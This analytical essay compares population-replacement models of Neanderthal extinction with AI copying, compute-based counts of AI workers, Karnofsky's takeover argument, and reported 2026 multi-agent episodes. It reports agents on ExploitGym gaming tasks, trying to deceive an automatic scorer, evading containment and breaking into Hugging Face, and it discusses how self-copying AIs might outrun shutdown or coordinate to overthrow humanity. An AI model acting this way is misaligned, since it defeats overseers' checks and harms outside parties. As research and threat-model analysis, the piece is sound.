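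A group's share of a population can grow through steady immigration, even if its members have no more children than anyone else. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* isolates this effect by assuming that small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal tribes and interbreed with them, coming from a population too large to be depleted. If two newcomers replace two of every 30 breeding adults in each round, then after 77 rounds, or 7,700 years at one round per century, 99% of people carry only the modern human version of a given gene. However, a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a much older one from the Altai mountains, which is evidence against such a regular inflow. The paper suggests that some groups remained isolated.

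An inflow can even make up for slower reproduction. Suppose newcomers fill 2% of all vacancies in each generation but, once settled, have a growth rate 1% per generation below the residents'. They still take over, because new arrivals more than replace the loss. If the inflow fills only 0.5% of vacancies, each group ends up with about half the population. If the inflow stops, the newcomers slowly disappear.

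Faster reproduction needs no inflow from outside, since every member adds to the growth, but it can fail at the start. In Shultz and colleagues' model, a single band with the 22% advantage has an 18% chance of taking over the whole row, against 1% without it, so about four in five such bands would still die out. An inflow would give the same people further attempts, so early failures in the Levant are compatible with a modest advantage as well as with none.

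A demographic edge improves a population's chance of winning, but faster turnover alone does not. The death rate does not appear in Shultz and colleagues' formula for that chance. If every band dies and is replaced by a copy twice as often, the contest ends in half the time with the same odds.

### When being few is enough

All these models include a rival population. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without one. It simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for 10,000 years, ten times per setting, using the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50.

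Allee effects, the difficulties that arise when a population is sparse, such as failing to find a partner or lacking helpers, were more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a year is 33% × N/(N + A), where N is the population and A is the strength of these effects. With 1,000 people and an A of 301, the share falls to 25%, and the average gap between births rises from three years to four. A four-year gap is normal for many hunter-gatherers, but all ten simulated populations died out. Vaesen and colleagues add that modern humans could have harmed Neanderthals without competing with them, by settling between their groups and cutting them off from one another.

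Other evidence suggests that Neanderthals were already vulnerable. In the simulations of Spain and Portugal in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025), they were already declining, mostly in coastal refuges, when modern humans arrived. *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (2026) reports that estimates of their effective population fell by roughly 20% once geneticists allowed for genes that had passed from modern humans to Neanderthals. In a survey of 216 researchers in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021), population size scored highest of the proposed causes of Neanderthals' disappearance, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, while competitive advantages of modern humans averaged 2.4.

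These dangers are much smaller for a population of eight billion. In the same formula, with A at 301, the gap between births grows by less than four seconds. Random variation in family size also matters far less, typically shifting a population of 5,000 by about 1% in a generation but one of eight billion by about a thousandth of 1%. Something else would have to reduce humanity to scattered groups of a few thousand before these dangers returned. If that decline came from a non-growing rival with a 2% advantage per generation, it would take about 18,000 years.

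### Which advantage AI copying resembles

Of the three advantages, AI copying is closest to a steady inflow. An operator starts each new instance from a stored file, which can be reused indefinitely. If every instance of a model stopped today, someone could start more tomorrow, just as new migrants could arrive after modern humans died out in Kolodny and Feldman's simulated Europe. If humans died out today, nobody could bring them back. In the simulation, the fact that only one side could return after dying out was enough to make its victory certain.

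Migration was enough for replacement only because the newcomers took places that residents needed and the residents could not stop them from coming. Neanderthals had no control over what happened in Africa. People own the computers on which AI models run, and for now they decide how many instances to start. They could start fewer, or stop entirely by deleting every copy of the model file, although that becomes difficult once copies have spread to many owners.

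A large starting number would matter less than people might expect from arguments about huge populations of AI workers. If there were as many AI instances as people, both were equally good at keeping their places, and only chance affected the outcome, one side would take more than 100 billion years to displace the other. That assumes a human generation time of 25 years. Faster turnover would shorten this time without favouring either side.

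Copying also counts as faster reproduction only if having more instances running leads to more new ones. Suppose a company can start 1,000 instances an hour, however many are already running, and never stops any. Their hourly growth rate per head falls from 100% in the second hour to 0.1% after 1,000 hours, when a million are running. This inflow would become reproduction if the instances' own work paid for the chips on which further instances ran. Twice as many instances could then start twice as many new ones, and their growth would compound for as long as they could keep getting chips.

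## Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI could win by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He argued that even AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Other writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that could invent new weapons or manipulate people at will. The essay contains no population model, but like the replacement models it relies on numbers and growth.

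1. Someone builds an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training the system takes vastly more compute than running one copy. The compute used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent or buy more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their number could quickly reach billions.
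4. The AIs coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.
5. Some of them obtain servers and property that people cannot shut down.
6. From there they gather enough money, human allies, robots and weapons to kill, enslave or confine everyone.

Karnofsky assumes step 4 for the sake of argument. He left whether and why AIs would attack to later essays, so he concludes only that they could win if they tried.

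The AIs in Karnofsky's argument are also more capable than "human-level" suggests. He thinks each might have the skills of an unusually highly paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. They never sleep, and they act together on a larger scale than any human population has managed. Shultz and colleagues objected that the neutral model of Neanderthal replacement hid an advantage in its starting conditions. A similar objection applies here, because numbers matter in Karnofsky's argument only if the AIs are united. Several hundred million talented people scattered across the world's companies would be no threat to everyone else unless they had a common plan.

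### Where the several hundred million copies come from

Karnofsky's estimate is a single division. Engineers measure both training and running in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute an AI would need. In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, he assumes that training the first human-level system, around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Then

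10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 320 million years.

That is enough to run 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

Only the ratio of the two inputs matters, so a tenfold change in either one changes the answer tenfold.

| Compute used for training | Copies at 10^13 FLOP per second each | Copies at 10^14 | Copies at 10^15 |
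|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^30 FLOP | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^31 FLOP | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute her report expected to be available in 2036. With the report's values for both, there would be 3.2 million copies, fewer than the population of Berlin. Karnofsky points out that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a larger population than his, but they also put the first human-level system later.

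Because the estimate is for copies running "for a year each", the number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer owns the hardware and training took three months, the same machines could run almost 1.3 billion copies at once. If training took two years, they could run 160 million. A reader of the essay pointed out that a developer who rented the hardware might have no money left to run any copies. The reply in the comments was that a developer who had raised so much for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked.

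The compute used for one training run may also be the wrong base for the count. In the comments on *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay that uses the same method as Karnofsky, one reader argued for counting all the world's compute. The reader reasoned that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid all other customers for chips because it would earn more from each one, and that if the model leaked, people everywhere would run it. Another reader replied that existing contracts tie up much of the world's compute, and that customers would need time to start buying from the company. The world's total compute seems more relevant to a contest with humanity, and the training-run figure to the first few months.

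The replacement law helps show how much these uncertainties matter. Starting from 320 million copies and 8 billion people, AI instances need 4.6 doublings to equal the number of people and 14.6 to outnumber them 1,000 to 1. New AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, instances would equal the number of people in about three and a half years and outnumber them 1,000 to 1 in about 11 years. A starting population ten times smaller would add only two and a half years. The estimate in step 2 could therefore be badly wrong without affecting the argument much, provided that the growth in step 3 continues. If growth stalled, the size of the AI population would depend mostly on the starting number.

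### How many AI workers could existing chips run?

We can now compare Karnofsky's estimate with one based on real hardware. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's chips that the company could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million (*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*).

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI used two methods to convert this output into a number of human workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. However, on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which for an eight-hour day implies between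 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The final figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

Epoch AI contrasts this with the older approach of dividing a company's compute by that of a human brain. That approach gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's chips, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain. Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run a copy also comes from comparisons with the brain, and it now looks too high for systems like GPT-5. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for a worker's day, roughly a sixth of what he allowed for a copy running around the clock. But GPT-5 could not do everything that a remote worker can, so a copy of the system he had in mind might need more.

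His training figure, 10^30 FLOP, is much further from present conditions. The chips that OpenAI used to run models in 2025 performed about 10^25 FLOP a day, so training his system in a year would take the equivalent of about 270 times as many chips. Much of his large population therefore comes from the assumption that one developer will have far more hardware than any had in 2025.

The newest estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026), includes some chips that have not been made yet. Li and Bye used the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. With the most capable current models, the agents would supply as many working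 hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent runs all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works 40, this corresponds to 33 million to 167 million agents running at once.

With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. All these figures assume that every chip runs agents, but companies also need chips for training and experiments. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, as Li and Bye assume in their revenue calculation, they could run 7 million to 33 million of the most capable agents.

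*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a less thorough estimate from the personal blog 01.me, gives a figure of only 6.8 million digital workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods is to calculate how many workers AI companies' revenue could pay for, so the estimate partly measures demand.

| Estimate | Hardware | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Compute used to train a future system | 320 million copies for a year |
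| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million human equivalents (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me, March 2026 | The world's existing chips | 6.8 million working 40 hours a week |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Chips made in 2025–2027, capable models | 33–167 million agents, or 140–700 million full-time workers by hours |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | The same chips, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion agents, or 8 billion full-time workers by hours |

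Li and Bye's range for the most capable models is within a factor of ten of Karnofsky's 320 million, but this is partly coincidence, because he estimated what one developer could run around 2036 and they counted several years of the whole world's chip production. The comparison does suggest that estimates of hundreds of millions of AI workers don't depend on his particular figures. Buying more chips is also no longer the only way to run more AI workers. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

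### Why an instance is not a person

These figures are not head counts, because the number of workers that one running copy represents depends on how its output is converted into human work. 01.me's worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second, about 12 times the pace that Epoch AI assumes for human thought. An instance that kept this up for 24 hours would produce 8.6 million tokens. One of Epoch AI's methods equates that to 36 days of human thinking and the other to between 1 and 11 days of software work, so the same copy could count as anything from one worker to three dozen.

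These conversions also apply only to tasks the models can do. In November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. A million workers who all lack the same skill cannot make up for it by working longer hours. The comparison can also favour the AIs, because they can already do some things no person can.

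The output of copies doesn't simply add up, either. Some work has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the result of the last. Copies of one model also tend to share the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them checking a plan may all miss the same mistake.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, says it is unclear how to tell AI systems apart, and therefore how to count them. In the Neanderthal models, each person has one body, which eats, occupies land and can have children. An AI instance has no body of its own, and one copy of a model loaded onto a set of chips can hold many conversations at once. In a contest over resources, the amount of compute and what the AIs can do with it probably matter more than the number of instances.

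### Bodies, rival owners and warning signs

Karnofsky expected the objection that AIs without bodies would be harmless. He answered that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He also asked readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thought this would worry most people, and that a large population of disembodied AIs should worry them too. The comparison shows that harm does not require a body, but AIs would be more vulnerable than the people on the other planet, who have their own food and power, because AIs depend on chips and electricity that people here maintain.

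People could switch off the servers, which corresponds to stopping the migration in Kolodny and Feldman's model of Neanderthal replacement. Karnofsky accepts that this would make the AIs' task harder, but he thinks they could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's computers while appearing to do its work. A fairly small protected site could house a huge number of AIs. Using few AIs would not remove the danger either, because there would then be many idle or poorly guarded computers. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more.

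He concedes less to the idea that many companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. If the AIs share goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate, he argues, what matters is how the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans compare, not who owns the AIs. This reply is valid but depends entirely on step 4. A reader objected that even a small difference in goals might prevent powerful AIs from cooperating. The answer in the comments was that cooperation was an assumption of the essay, but that AIs built by similar methods might well resemble one another more than they resemble people.

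The AIs might not cooperate so easily. Bales notes that cooperation depends on whether people have something to offer the AIs, and on whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that an AI that needs allies with different values should expect a smaller share of the winnings, so an attempt to take power is less attractive to it than to an AI that could win alone. This weakens Karnofsky's version of the argument more than the one about superintelligence, because his human-level AIs cannot win without very many allies. The problem may largely disappear if they are all copies of one model with the same goals. Whether copies do act together is partly an empirical question, and events in 2026 provided some evidence.

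Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation with civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. A reader replied that a clear warning should unite humans too, because an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas civil wars divide people with competing interests. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, given humanity's uneven record of cooperating on global problems. Early incidents might also be ambiguous. Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave well while their numbers grow, so that the few visible failures look like ordinary faults.

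### A population as soon as training ends

Karnofsky's AIs need time to multiply from hundreds of millions to billions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence rather than human-level AI, think the first large population would appear almost immediately. They explain why in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human takes decades to raise and educate, but once a company has trained one AI, it can copy the finished "adult" onto as many computers as it has. Population growth that takes people centuries could therefore take minutes. They conclude that once AI is clever enough to take over with a million instances, a million instances will soon exist.

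They are clearly right about copying time. But a company that releases a new model usually runs it on chips that were running an older one. The new lineage then replaces the old one within hours or days, while the total amount of AI work changes much less. This is a nearly perfect case of competitive replacement, since both models need the same chips, but it replaces another AI rather than humans. The change affects people only if the new model can do things the old one could not, or if the company adds hardware.

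Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day among them gives about 1,100 tokens a second per instance, far more than a single conversation needs. Yudkowsky and Soares may be counting loaded copies of the model, each of which serves many users at once. They do not rely on the number, because they doubt that instances will ever closely resemble individual people. They think a superintelligence could be dangerous without a civilization's worth of copies, whereas Karnofsky's argument requires large numbers because each of his AIs is only about as able as a person.

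### An argument about Neanderthals

On 25 July 2024, the day after Carlsmith posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters Matthew Barnett and Erich Grunewald applied the Neanderthal case directly to AI in an exchange there. Barnett began with reasons to expect no violent takeover. He argued that war is costly and risky, and that an AI could get much of what it wanted by selling its work and accumulating wealth legally. He expected that no single AI would be in charge and that AIs would have no strong reason to unite against people. If a war for control of the world did come, he thought both sides would probably include AIs and humans. He did not assume that AIs would be weak, stupid or bad at coordinating.

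Grunewald replied that all these considerations had also applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for modern humans, Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and trade might have been safer. No one commanded all modern humans, who probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals disappeared anyway. Grunewald added that AIs might compete with people for land and energy. They might also far outnumber people and multiply faster, as modern humans probably did compared with Neanderthals. He said the analogy was neither perfect nor conclusive.

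In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence when it lives alongside a more intelligent one, although he considered the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent rather weak. He rejected the claim that a more intelligent population will by default develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless it shares the other's values. He thought many people worried about AI believed this second claim.

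The "sometimes" claim needs only one clear example, but Neanderthals may be a slightly less clear one than both men assumed. Small populations or failing food supplies might have wiped out at least some Neanderthal groups without any competition. Even if competition was decisive, modern humans could have prevailed because their death rate was slightly lower, without being more intelligent.

The "default" claim needs much more evidence. One extinction cannot show how often such contests end in extinction, and the replacement models don't include goals. The models do support the claim that a population with a constant growth advantage will eliminate another that needs the same limited resources, whatever either intends. So Barnett is right that a difference in intelligence or values does not by itself make extinction the normal outcome. But his arguments about the costs of war do not answer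 Grunewald's point about resources, because replacement in these models does not require war.

Barnett's lawful alternative does not remove the competition for resources either. An AI that grows rich by selling its services can buy land and energy, which leaves less for others unless the supply grows too. Later in the thread, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that after taking power peacefully, AI systems might decide that people use too many resources, reduce their rights by legal means and then cull the population, leaving a small number in something like a nature reserve. Barnett agreed that people should try to shape such a future, but thought a peaceful transfer of wealth and power to AIs would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself.

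## What large groups of AI copies did in 2026

Karnofsky assumed that human-level AIs would work together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results. The company meant the agents to work alone, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them worked together. Two months later, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work as an organized team on a single mathematical problem.

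### The July incident

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents began using an unsanctioned message board on 8 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

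Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the prescribed way, as ExploitGym's developers estimate is true of 30–40% of its tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours the group could work out the right answer to any task. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to deceive the scorer, and METR inferred that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

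Participation spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the intrusion began, over 90% joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew it was unethical and outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused. The 90% figure covers only agents that were already cheating together. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board, so we can't tell how many of them would have joined.

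The group also developed a division of labour. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of another agent with the same task and, while active, sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Others sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

METR believes the group did things a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even with much more time. But the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and its members sometimes came into conflict. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was.

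Fifty-three agents had posted on the board after three hours, 76 after six hours and about 1,200 by 13 July. The increase came from running agents that discovered the board and from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, not from agents reproducing. OpenAI controlled these arrivals, which are closer to the stream of immigrants in Flores's model than to a birth rate.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

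The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

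The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each averaged 13 million tokens and about three messages an hour. Under Epoch AI's methods of converting tokens into human work, the agents did the equivalent of 65 to 2,200 years of full-time work in less than four days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is probably a few hundred dollars per agent.

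OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups and encouraged them to try different approaches. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

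The run also doesn't show how much the result depended on the number of agents rather than the ability of each one. OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best-known model at the time, and switched partway through to a version with more training. A much larger group of weaker agents might have found nothing. It is also unclear how many agents the proof needed. The full run used up to 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler solution, but Navier–Stokes was a different and harder problem, and OpenAI did not report trying it with a smaller group.

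### What an extra copy adds

Several experiments in 2026 varied the number of agents on the same tasks. The simplest approach is to let each agent work alone and keep the best result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working this way achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Teams whose members could communicate kept improving for longer. From 10 to 20 agents, each added agent raised the score by 1.27% in teams and by 0.64% when the agents worked separately. With 100 agents in total, several teams of moderate size did better than a single team or 100 agents working alone.

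The same experiments offer some evidence that numbers can make up for ability. At equal cost, teams of ten agents running a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, overtook agents running OpenAI's more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably favours the small model, because Qwen's cost includes only chip time, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is based on the price per token, which presumably includes a profit.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits an equation to the performance of AI agents that do AI research. With N agents working for time t, the score is

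P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1),

and α, β and γ are constants. Because g depends on the logarithm of N, going from 100 to 1,000 agents adds about as much to it as going from 10 to 100. The score itself flattens further as it approaches 100.

Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a share p of a task can be split among s agents, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speed-up to

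1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents on tasks with different numbers of dependent steps and found that the law set a clear upper limit on their gains. The groups gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps mostly had to be done in order. The table applies the law's formula to the group sizes OpenAI used in September.

| Share of the work that agents can do in parallel | Greatest speed-up with 100 agents | Greatest speed-up with 10,000 agents |
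|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 99 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 909 times |

Adding agents can also make a group less efficient or less accurate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group of o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from 103 to 187, but a measure of the group's efficiency fell from 95% to 47%. For GPT-5-mini, efficiency fell from 95% to 30%. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the performance of a group of identical models rises and then falls as the group grows. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in logical reasoning was 27% lower with eight agents than with one. These models are much weaker than those OpenAI ran in July and September, so the best group size has probably grown since.

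The number of instances is therefore a poor measure of what they could do together. Ten thousand agents doing separate jobs might well produce 10,000 times as much as one, but they could gain far less from their numbers when working on a single plan. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because his AIs can earn money separately but have to work together to overthrow humanity.

### Shared dispositions and shared errors

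The July agents began cooperating almost at once, whereas hominin bands meeting for the first time might not have had a common language or any reason to trust each other. The agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own. METR suggests this was because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran one internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

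The agents may not have needed to be copies of one another to cooperate. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents also shared a goal, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. The incident supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs built by similar methods can cooperate, but it doesn't show what would happen if AIs from rival companies had to divide the gains.

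The July agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records. OpenAI had not set it up that way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. They got the mistaken idea from the paper describing ExploitGym and repeated it to newcomers on the board. Three days later, hundreds of them were breaking into another company's computers to learn how to defeat the nonexistent check.

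Statisticians have a standard formula for how much independent information a group provides when its members' errors are correlated. If r is the correlation between any two members' errors, N members are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, and 10,000 copies are worth ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a similar law, which researchers can fit to a small trial to find out whether more agents would still add independent evidence or the group has reached a ceiling. Variety helps more than numbers here. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents that differed from each other matched or beat 16 identical ones.

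Correlated errors do less harm when someone can check the results. One correct proof was enough to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, however many of the 10,000 agents had gone wrong, and Lean could confirm that proof. But the checker should not share the weaknesses of what it checks. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July records and found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

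### Death rates set from outside

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Activity on the board fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

A large population is fairly safe from random deaths like those in Kolodny and Feldman's simulation. Size gives much less protection when one event can stop thousands of instances at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) attributes this risk to shared model weights and infrastructure.

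The operator can also cause such an event on purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which explains the system in more detail, the output also stops if the system fails. Unlike animals, these instances stop unless the system keeps permitting them to run. In Flores's corrected model, a 4% difference in death rates decides which population survives, while OpenAI can raise the death rate of its research instances from zero to 100% in about half a minute.

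People have to notice a problem before they can stop it. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after about two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

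A halt leaves the stored model intact, so the lineage survives. After the July incident, OpenAI went further with the internal research model by deactivating it, encrypting it and barring its own researchers from using it. This is about as close to extinction as a lineage can come while someone still has the file, though OpenAI could presumably reverse it.

Neither case can show whether AI copies could maintain a population against human opposition. OpenAI started the agents, paid for their chips and electricity, and could decide how long they ran. Their birth and death rates therefore reflect the company's decisions and are weak evidence of how well the agents would compete for resources by themselves. The July agents gained access to an outside computer system, but in METR's account they used it for online research and as a base for the intrusion, not to run more copies of themselves.

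Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research computers. Suppose it stopped 999 of every 1,000 instances, but the rest were running elsewhere and doubling every hour. The population would return to its original size in ten hours, as long as the remaining instances could get enough chips.

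## Copying in hours and the limit set by the supply of chips

If every instance of a model started another one each hour and none stopped, one instance would become 1,000 in ten hours and 100 million in just under 27. An hour is a plausible copying time, because a one-terabyte model file takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit connection and the receiving machines then have to load it. In the replacement law, doubling every hour is an edge of 69% per hour (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2) over any population of constant size. That is more than seven million times the 2% edge per generation that could have removed the Neanderthals.

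All these copies need chips to run on, and if their number doubled every hour, the shortage would appear suddenly. Hardware with room for 100 million instances would still be more than 99% idle seven hours before it filled up, and half idle one hour before. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made through 2027 could run between 33 million and 1.9 billion agents. Starting from a single instance, hourly doubling would reach the low estimate in 25 hours and the high one in 31. A carrying capacity almost 60 times larger would therefore delay the limit by only six hours, but the final population would also be almost 60 times larger.

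Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that the supply of chips limits copying, and they add in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that people can build more computers "at the speed of industry".

### Once the chips are full

The logistic equation shows what happens next. Growth per head is r × (1 − N/K), where N is now the number of running instances, K is the number that the chips can run, and r is the growth rate when there are plenty of idle chips. Suppose manufacturers keep adding chips, so that K grows at a steady rate k. The instances catch up with the hardware until they also grow at rate k, which happens when

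N/K = 1 − k/r.

If the world's compute triples in a year, its growth rate, k, is about 0.0125% per hour. AI instances that double every hour (r = 69% per hour) then fill 99.98% of the chips. If they doubled once a week, they would still fill 97%. Copying 168 times more slowly would thus reduce the population by only 3%, because nearly all of its growth comes from new hardware.

Few chips seem to be idle now. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* expects a shortage soon if present trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents or long tasks. The shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. A model that began copying itself would therefore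 mostly have to take chips from other work, and the owners of that work would have a reason to notice.

### The stock of compute and its growth

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A newer Google chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that perhaps 16 million of these were running by then, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

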